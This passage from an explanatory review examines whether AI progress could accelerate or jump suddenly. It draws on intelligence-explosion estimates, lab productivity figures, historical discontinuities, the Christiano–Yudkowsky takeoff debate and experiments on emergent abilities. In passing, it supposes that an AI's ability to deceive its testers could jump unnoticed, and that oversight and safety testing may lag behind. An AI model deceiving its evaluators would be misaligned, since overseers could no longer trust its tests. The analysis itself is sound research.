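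Forethought also considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible in itself, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. But this is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

A more important reply is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Whether this is true greatly affects r. Erdil and colleagues warn that their counts of researchers may miss the contribution of growing computation. Suppose the number of researchers and the amount of computation grew equally fast in the past and mattered equally. An r of 1.44 would then fall to 0.72 if only the researchers multiplied, and the loop would slow down. If experiments multiplied at the same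 rate as researchers, r would stay at 1.44.

Sceptics answer that results from small experiments may not carry over to large models. Progress may depend on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and a fixed number of chips allows only a few of those. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is a fair point, but the number of researchers rose over the same period, which may have made up for the smaller number of large experiments.

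Some evidence also supports the sceptics. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and others found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that algorithms for initial training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Some of the best new algorithms may therefore help only with more computation. In the extreme case, improvements would raise capability only until they required more chips than were available. But researchers might have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have ever more computation, and they might look for different ones if the supply were fixed.

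Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. It expects the exact value within that range to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, although the table already shows a threefold gap when labour has grown a thousandfold. Allowing for the shortage of computation, it puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%. Its definition is very demanding, requiring effective training computation (computation adjusted for better software) to rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Much smaller accelerations could still outpace regulators and safety researchers.

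### What the laboratories report

Most of the figures on how much AI helps AI research come from the companies that build it. Cunningham and colleagues collected several from 2026:

- Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR gave figures between 1.4 and 2.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
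- In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI said that the share of its research computation going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These all suggest that AI is speeding up research, but they don't measure by how much. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. OpenAI's hundredfold rise is hard to interpret without the starting share, since it could end at 1% of research computation or at half of it. In the companies' own tests, models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours per problem, but they still fail most of the complex debugging problems.

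Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without added staff or chips. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, those 0.065 points increase research output by about 1%. In the long run, that yields another 1% gain in efficiency, and the loop sustains itself. If each point raises productivity by less than that, each round of gains is smaller than the last.

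Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes research four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the gain per point is probably smaller. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

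A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, a 1% gain from outside the loop brings another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. If AI has only doubled productivity since early 2025, the total is 1.4%. Progress could therefore become much faster than without the loop. Much of the danger in the third version of the argument would remain even without the explosion.

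The comparison of 9% with 15% is fragile. The 15% assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest listed estimate, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would already exceed it. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. The 15% also depends on an estimate of the returns to research, calculated by dividing one growth rate by the other. When Erdil and colleagues tried this shortcut on chess, it gave 2.4 instead of 0.83. If it overestimated returns by the same factor here, the threshold would be about 45%.

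The 9% is also an average over more than a year of models. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the value rose steadily from zero and the fourfold figure is right, the latest point would be worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. If productivity only doubled, the latest point would be worth about 9%. A reasonable best guess from this calculation is that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the calculation can't rule out that it is.

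### Acceleration in some places and not others

AI may speed up some parts of its own development much more than others, and the slow parts then limit the total gain. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows again. An observer could mistake a spurt for the start of an explosion.

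They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow abilities than in broad ones. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI can try many solutions and keep the ones that work. Good judgement is much harder to check. Software, mathematics and computer attacks could therefore advance quickly while most of the economy changes slowly.

In reality, the number of chips grows too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself on fixed hardware might therefore do so with help from the wider economy. This route is slower, and people can obstruct it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months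 of 2026.

Outsiders may not see an acceleration until well after it starts. There is almost no public information on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research, which is one of the numbers Cunningham and colleagues most want. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, calls the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues want the companies to track it in a standard way, but expect each to hesitate to share its figures for fear of competitors and regulators.

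If AI does speed up AI research, it could also speed up work on safeguards, and Shah and colleagues may give it more of that work. But AI seems to help most where results are easy to check. Testing whether a program runs faster takes minutes, whereas researchers have no similarly quick test of whether a safeguard will hold against a more capable system than any they have built. Safety research could therefore speed up less than the research that makes AI more capable.

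## Jumps in the history of other technologies

A model of how AI progress might break from its trend can't show how often such breaks actually happen in technology. If progress in other technologies almost never jumps, anyone who expects a jump in AI has to explain why AI is different. AI Impacts looked for past cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020.

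### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers searched for inventions that might have caused a sudden advance, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions. For each, they chose something measurable, such as the speed of an Atlantic crossing, and collected historical data on it.

They expressed the size of a jump in years. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and an invention has since raised it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the quantity reached that level 95 years early. For quantities that grow by a constant percentage, they extended an exponential curve instead of a straight line.

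They counted only jumps of more than ten years. They also judged, subjectively, whether each jump was *robust*, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Even a huge jump might not count as robust if the earlier figures were sparse or erratic.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes an investigation of 38 trends, although its opening gives the number as 37. The researchers found 63 events that produced jumps, and ten of these produced robust jumps worth more than a century of progress.

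| Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
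| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

Another five events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. The other 48 departed from trends that were too unclear for the departures to mean much.

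An invention's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a jump. Penicillin, for example, did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Some jumps had little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a long message would have arrived sooner by ship.

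### Aeroplanes and missiles

Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, although people had been flying aeroplanes since 1903. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly only a few hundred feet, at a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. Even if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for liners, which is too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

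Over the next 16 years, planes gained speed and range. The added speed did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record reflected 16 years of improvement all at once.

The speed of weapons crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1957 for a similar reason, and here physics ruled out a small increase. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its launch speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it has to launch at about 5 kilometres a second, which gives an average speed over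 the ground of about 7,000 knots, compared with 288 knots for the fastest plane in AI Impacts' record. At half the launch speed, the missile would cover only a quarter of the distance.

The first successful intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, flew at about 10,000 knots. Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds and anyone could calculate the speed a rocket needed to reach another continent. The record for crossings contained no sign of the jump because no missile had appeared in it before.

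Both cases support the threshold version of the argument. They also show that a threshold doesn't have to come as a surprise if somebody is tracking the missing ingredient, which was range in both cases. They provide little evidence about early arrival, because AI Impacts compared events with extrapolated trends rather than with what people expected at the time.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the strongest explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. Then, in 1945, nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT.

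No steadily improving technology explains this jump in the way that better planes explain the one in 1919. Earlier explosives released chemical energy, while a nuclear weapon releases energy from the nucleus of the atom, which holds far more of it. Grace lists three other features that may have contributed. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Physicists also understood the possibility late, when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. (Szilard had conceived the chain reaction only 12 years before the first bomb.)

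The last feature is critical mass. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a lump of material smaller than the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out, so half a critical mass produces no explosion at all.

Nuclear weapons are the best historical support for the version in which progress breaks from its trend. But they needed an unfamiliar source of energy, and new principles of that kind are rare. The superconductor in the table also followed a surprise in basic science. However, Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 scientific advances of similar importance, and very few of them appear among the jumps.

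### How far to trust the count

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32%. It chose trends that it thought likely to contain jumps, so it treats this figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Four of the ten events in the table also come from records for crossing the Atlantic, which exclude any vehicle or cable that can't get all the way across.

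Whether a technology jumped also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per unit of weight. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of the same explosive power, though the evidence for this was weak.

The assumed shape of the earlier trend can matter even more. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* comes from extrapolating exponential growth in ship size. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. But those warships had grown faster than exponentially, along something close to a hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. It could hardly have been earlier, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size about that many years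 later. Neither curve predicted that nobody would build a larger ship for about forty years.

The jump in explosives appears whether we draw a straight line or an exponential curve through the figures above. Nuclear weapons arrived about three million years ahead of the straight line and about 5,600 years ahead of the exponential curve.

The probability these findings imply for AI depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per data point. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which gives a 1% chance of one in a decade. But 1.4% of all new data points were jumps of this kind. If AI developers set 50 new records in a decade, and each has a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one is about 50%. The yearly rate is too low for a fast-moving field because it includes long periods in which little happened, while the rate per data point is probably too high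 because people picked the trends for their jumps.

A century of progress is also too large a jump to look for in AI. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 145,000, turning a one-hour horizon into roughly 70 years of full-time work. A two-year jump would multiply it by 11, which would still be alarming, but AI Impacts' method would not count a jump that small.

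Neither of the two AI trends in the study contains a jump of more than ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which covered just two years. But even a four-year jump could be serious for a government that needs four years to pass a law.

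Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it, although physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. If AI follows this pattern, a jump would be a reason to expect further fast progress. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check, and it has exceptions. After Egypt's burst of pyramid building, nearly 4,000 years passed before anyone built a taller structure.

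### Why gradualists expect smooth progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an influential case for gradual progress in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. Developers have good reason to build that earlier version. If investors would pay some sum for an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth paying half as much six months earlier for one that could transform it.

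Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast. He predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Christiano expected growth to accelerate without a discontinuity, so the tipping-point argument could hold even if he is right.

Shah and colleagues explain that a field with thousands of researchers should progress smoothly because its work divides into many subproblems. Suppose there are 100 equally important subproblems, and progress in the field is the average of progress on each. A breakthrough worth ten years on one subproblem then moves the field forward by only about five weeks. If progress on each subproblem varies independently and by the same amount, progress in the whole field varies only a tenth as much.

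However, this smoothing depends heavily on the subproblems being independent. If progress on any two subproblems has a correlation of 0.25, the variation in the whole field never falls below half of that for a single subproblem, however many there are. Shah and colleagues reasonably expect the subproblems to be at least partly uncorrelated. But a larger training run or a better training method can improve many abilities at once, and averaging doesn't smooth out these shared improvements. They accept that a radical enough change of approach could create new subproblems and a different rate of progress. Averaging also fails when the subproblems are complements, since one bottleneck can hold back the whole field, as limited range held back aeroplanes.

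Shah and colleagues also cite Grace's work as evidence that the base rate of jumps is low. But in her 2020 summary, she concluded that jumps were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common", partly because the researchers had found many where they weren't looking for them.

AI Impacts' data support the gradualists on one important point. Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind contained 73 jumps, 32 of them equal to at least a century of progress. Six other trends roughly measured how well a product served its main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. They contained two jumps, both smaller than a century of progress. Six trends is a small sample, but this difference is what one would expect if people working hard on a goal take the easy gains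 early.

The same pattern is less comforting for dangerous abilities. Christiano himself wrote that features of a technology change rapidly all the time when nobody is trying to improve them. Developers work hard to make AI useful, but they don't try to make it good at deceiving its testers, so that ability might jump even while usefulness rises smoothly.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has long disputed gradualism. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to develop gradually, as agriculture and industry had. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question at length in September 2021, and MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, later published their conversations.

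Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful technology has precursors, but denied that a precursor with most of the technology must have a similar share of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining, but it was of little use. He compared a reactor in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones with one in which each leads to 1.001. If both start with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations the first has about 45 left and the second has 22 billion.

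After ten generations, though, the reactors have about 990,000 and 1,010,000 neutrons, a difference of only about 2%. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, while developers currently take months to produce a new generation of AI models. The analogy therefore holds only if AI improves itself in very short cycles. Yudkowsky thought the interval between AI that is mediocre at improving itself and AI that is great at it might be a month or even an hour, but the reactor example isn't evidence for this.

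Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so they will reach useful intermediate designs first. Yudkowsky replied that the example is still evidence about which designs are possible, since a fairly small genetic change opened up a huge range of abilities. It does show that such a change is possible, but not that AI developers will come across one after years of deliberately searching for anything that makes their systems more general.

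Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to hide much of the progress before a break. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years. Economic output could therefore stay on its usual path until an AI could get around such obstacles. If so, people who wait for AI to show up in economic statistics may get no warning, even if researchers can see its abilities improving.

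Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Yudkowsky considered it a break in the trend. Christiano estimated that it was a few years ahead of the trend, and attributed this to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records. On this account, progress was continuous relative to the resources invested. Christiano expected few opportunities for such jumps to remain once companies had invested trillions of dollars in AI, while Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might still come from a neglected part of the industry.

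Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted very little before the final break, which made it almost impossible to test in advance. Yudkowsky largely accepted this, saying he was more confident about later stages. This is a weakness, because a theory that fits both smooth and jumpy progress gains no support from either.

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which records remarks by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, restates the disagreement as a more testable question about whether early human-level AI comes mainly from existing systems moving up their improvement curves or from new systems on much steeper curves. Grace replied that what matters is whether one system does much better than the one before it. If existing systems reach human level first, their own trends give adequate warning. If a new kind of system overtakes them, as planes overtook ships, people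 can get warning only by tracking that system while it is still worse than the ones in use.

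## Experiments on whether language models gain abilities suddenly

AI researchers can run controlled experiments on language models, which they can't do with the history of a technology such as aviation. To check whether abilities appear abruptly while the inputs grow smoothly, they can train the same design at several sizes, stop a training run at many points, repeat it from different random starting values, or change only the prompt.

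A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss falls smoothly as developers increase computation, data and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. Both sides accept them but disagree about whether particular abilities, such as arithmetic, improve as smoothly as the loss.

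### Abilities that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work. In each, performance stayed close to random guessing across a range of model sizes and then rose well above it. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities first appeared, with computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

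| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Some experts had already drawn the wrong conclusion from results on the Word in Context test. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example in the prompt, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and about eight times the computation. A model's failure can therefore look like a limit of the whole approach shortly before a larger model succeeds.

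Wei and colleagues thought better training data might lower these scales. They also found that on six of the tasks, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

### Whether the scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token is (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is negative. The model then picks the right token with probability exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. But on a task with many steps, the score rises much more steeply if the test accepts only wholly correct answers. For example, if accuracy on each digit climbs from 50% to 90%, the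 average number of wrong digits in a five-digit answer falls from 2.5 to 0.5, while the share of wholly correct answers climbs from 3% to 59%.

A short test makes the change look even more sudden. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time gets a whole five-digit answer right 0.24% of the time. On a 100-question test, it has a 78% chance of getting none right, so it would probably seem to lack the ability completely.

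Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted only wholly correct answers, the ability seemed to emerge in the largest models. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. However, the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so these data can't rule out an abrupt change between those two sizes.

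Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under one of two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. With about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families, there are roughly 88,000 combinations of task, method and family (they put the number at about a million), and some would probably show a jump by chance.

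The multiple-choice rule can turn a small improvement in a model's probabilities into a large jump in its score, even though the answer is a single choice. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 27% scores zero on that question. If the right option rises to 26% and no other exceeds 25%, the model scores one. Google's LaMDA models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly under this rule, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. In the example, with the remaining probability spread almost evenly, the Brier score improves only from 0.77 to 0.73.

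Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced apparent emergence. They trained small networks to reproduce images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images that each network reproduced to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

An article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported this work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The heading goes well beyond the result. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded only that some reported cases of emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly did not claim that language models can't have such abilities.

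The main reply is that people often need the all-or-nothing result. A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, and a program that almost runs may be useless. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers might identify the smooth measure only after seeing the jump, and that it may be impossible to predict the score that matters from the smooth measure. Some tasks, such as writing working code, have no obvious smooth measure.

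If the mirage argument is right, it weakens the case for a break in the trend. But it is consistent with the threshold version, because a harm that requires every step to succeed is all-or-nothing, like a test that gives no partial credit.

### Thresholds in training loss

The next group of experiments held the data and design fixed and compared models by loss instead of size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

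On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were harder exams and mathematics problems, the models performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. A model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% at a loss of 2.2 and about 14% at 2.0, so the models went from guessing to beginning to learn the task with only a modest improvement in prediction.

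The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced the exam scores with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they warned that this can happen without the model getting better at the task. For example, a model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at finding the answer. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, where a smoothly improving Brier score might partly reflect better-calibrated guessing.

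In Du and colleagues' experiments, exam scores showed no sign of progress until the loss fell to 2.2, then climbed gradually, with plenty of partial successes. Scaling laws can predict when a planned model will reach that loss, but Du and colleagues had to train models past the threshold to find it. Developers who use different data or divide text into tokens differently can't assume that the same number applies to their models.

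*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a task where models had to resume a sequence they had seen earlier. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly gained the ability at a loss of about 0.065. Even two parts of this simple task had different thresholds, since the ability to continue the sequence after its first element appeared at a loss slightly above 0.1.

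Researchers still dispute whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, compares emergence to a phase transition and stresses that it is hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested.

### Luck in training

Most of this evidence comes from one training run at each size, because large models cost too much to train repeatedly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repeating the run. They trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40.

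At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of models that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly rose gradually. An apparent jump can therefore be partly luck. Suppose a smaller model has a 20% chance of learning some ability and a larger one has an 80% chance. If a developer trains one of each, there is a 64% chance that only the larger one will learn it, and a 4% chance that only the smaller one will.

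Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold in model size. Successful models first appeared abruptly at three layers when they varied the network's depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied its width. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use.) Only a minority of runs succeeded at these sizes, but most did at larger ones. The groups also remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of counting correct sums, so the scoring had not created them.

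Zhao and colleagues then tested real language models. They randomised the last part of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and retrained each 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the required multiple-choice format. At 10%, they split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. The larger model did so consistently at 10%. This confirms that luck can produce an apparent jump in a real model, but it is weak evidence about sudden gains in knowledge or reasoning, because the split was mainly between models that had learned the answer format and models that had not.

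In a third experiment, models turned statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguished the two, while some learned the wrong one and scored 0%. Safety testers who see how one model behaves in a new situation may therefore learn little about how another would behave, even if both had the same training data.

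In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that luck also affects when a model learns something. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved throughout training, and compared ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Those that did learn it did so at different times, although larger models learned it earlier on average.

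In each run, the probability of the correct digit stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. An ordinary graph of this probability could still hide early progress, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would be too small to see. But Baherwani and colleagues also trained a small model on an artificial task and tracked its loss, which would reveal that kind of progress. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply.

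In the artificial task, the model received 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on three of the first 16. Each sharp drop in the loss came when the model learned which three digits determined one of the outputs. When Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the right digits, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately, so the difficulty was mostly in finding those digits.

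Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that predicting text consists of many discrete skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. With 16 skills, the total loss would fall in visible steps, but with millions the steps would be too small to notice, so the loss would look smooth even if each skill arrived abruptly.

### Grokking and warning signs inside the model

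In *grokking*, which Alethea Power and others described in 2022, a small network first memorises its training examples but performs at chance on new ones. It can stay this way through a long period of further training, then improve abruptly until it answers new examples perfectly. Anyone who stopped the training before then would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Neel Nanda and others reported in 2023 that measures of what happens inside such a network improve gradually while its test performance still appears flat. If that is common, researchers could detect an ability before it affects behaviour. But the best internal measures require some understanding of how a network does the task, which researchers usually get by studying a network that can already do it. These measures would therefore be more likely to help researchers detect a dangerous ability early in the second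 model to develop it than in the first.

Grokking is also only loosely comparable to how large language models learn. Du and colleagues note that grokking can happen well after a network has overfitted its training data, whereas large models usually underfit theirs. But they suggest a large model may master some patterns, such as addition, long before it fits the rest of its data.

Baherwani and colleagues' results are less encouraging about internal warning signs, because the relevant attention patterns changed at the same time as performance. In the artificial task, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the right digits just as the loss dropped. The saved Pythia models were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so a gradual change within that interval could have gone unnoticed, but it would not have given much warning.

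In another respect, the models were almost able to do the task beforehand. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a model that had just learned a task into a copy saved before it had learned it, which recovered most of the missing performance. Evidently, the rest of the earlier network was already developed enough that changing a few components could produce most of the ability. This is close to a small-scale tipping point. It also suggests a way to look for latent abilities, although here the researchers needed the later model to know which patterns to copy.

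### How well scale predicts scores

Shah and colleagues base part of their case for continuity in inputs on broad scores, which average over many tasks. They cite a 2024 study by Owen that predicted overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU for models with ten times the computation of those he extrapolated from. His errors were as large as 20 percentage points. Errors of that size rule out the most extreme surprises, but a model predicted to score 50% could still score anywhere from 30% to 70%. Gadre and others predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models with a twentieth of the computation.

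Scores on individual tasks are harder to predict, and Owen found that they often did not follow the trend in the overall score. Ruan and others (2024) made some progress by combining data from many model families. Three underlying factors explained most of the variation in scores on eight benchmarks, and the most important factor rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computation. According to Shah and colleagues, this method accurately predicted abilities that Wei and colleagues had described as emergent. Some of the earlier jumps may have looked abrupt only because they were measured on about five models spread over a huge range of sizes.

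Extra training can also give developers advance notice of an ability. Zhao and colleagues cite Snell and others (2024), who found that models can show an emergent ability at a smaller scale if researchers train them specifically on that task. The smaller models may have the capacity for the ability but too few relevant examples in their original data. A developer could therefore train a current model on a task to estimate how its successor will perform without that training. The developer must think of the task first, so this method works better for known dangers than for unforeseen ones.

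Shah and colleagues also searched the literature for tasks on which performance went from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling. They found only a few, and describe two:

- GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems when its training computation rose more than tenfold.
- GPT-4 made one on Hindsight Neglect, a task that researchers had chosen because it was difficult for language models. Its training computation was probably about ten times that of GPT-3.5.

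Shah and colleagues cite fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A developer that trained intermediate models in that time might find a more gradual rise in ability, but one that went straight to a model ten times larger would get the whole change at once.

On most tasks where emergence was reported, performance jumped by no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues think that this limits the danger, because the most serious harms require complex plans and therefore high reliability. Their argument is weaker when an attacker can easily check each result and discard the failures, since a 50% success rate may then be enough.

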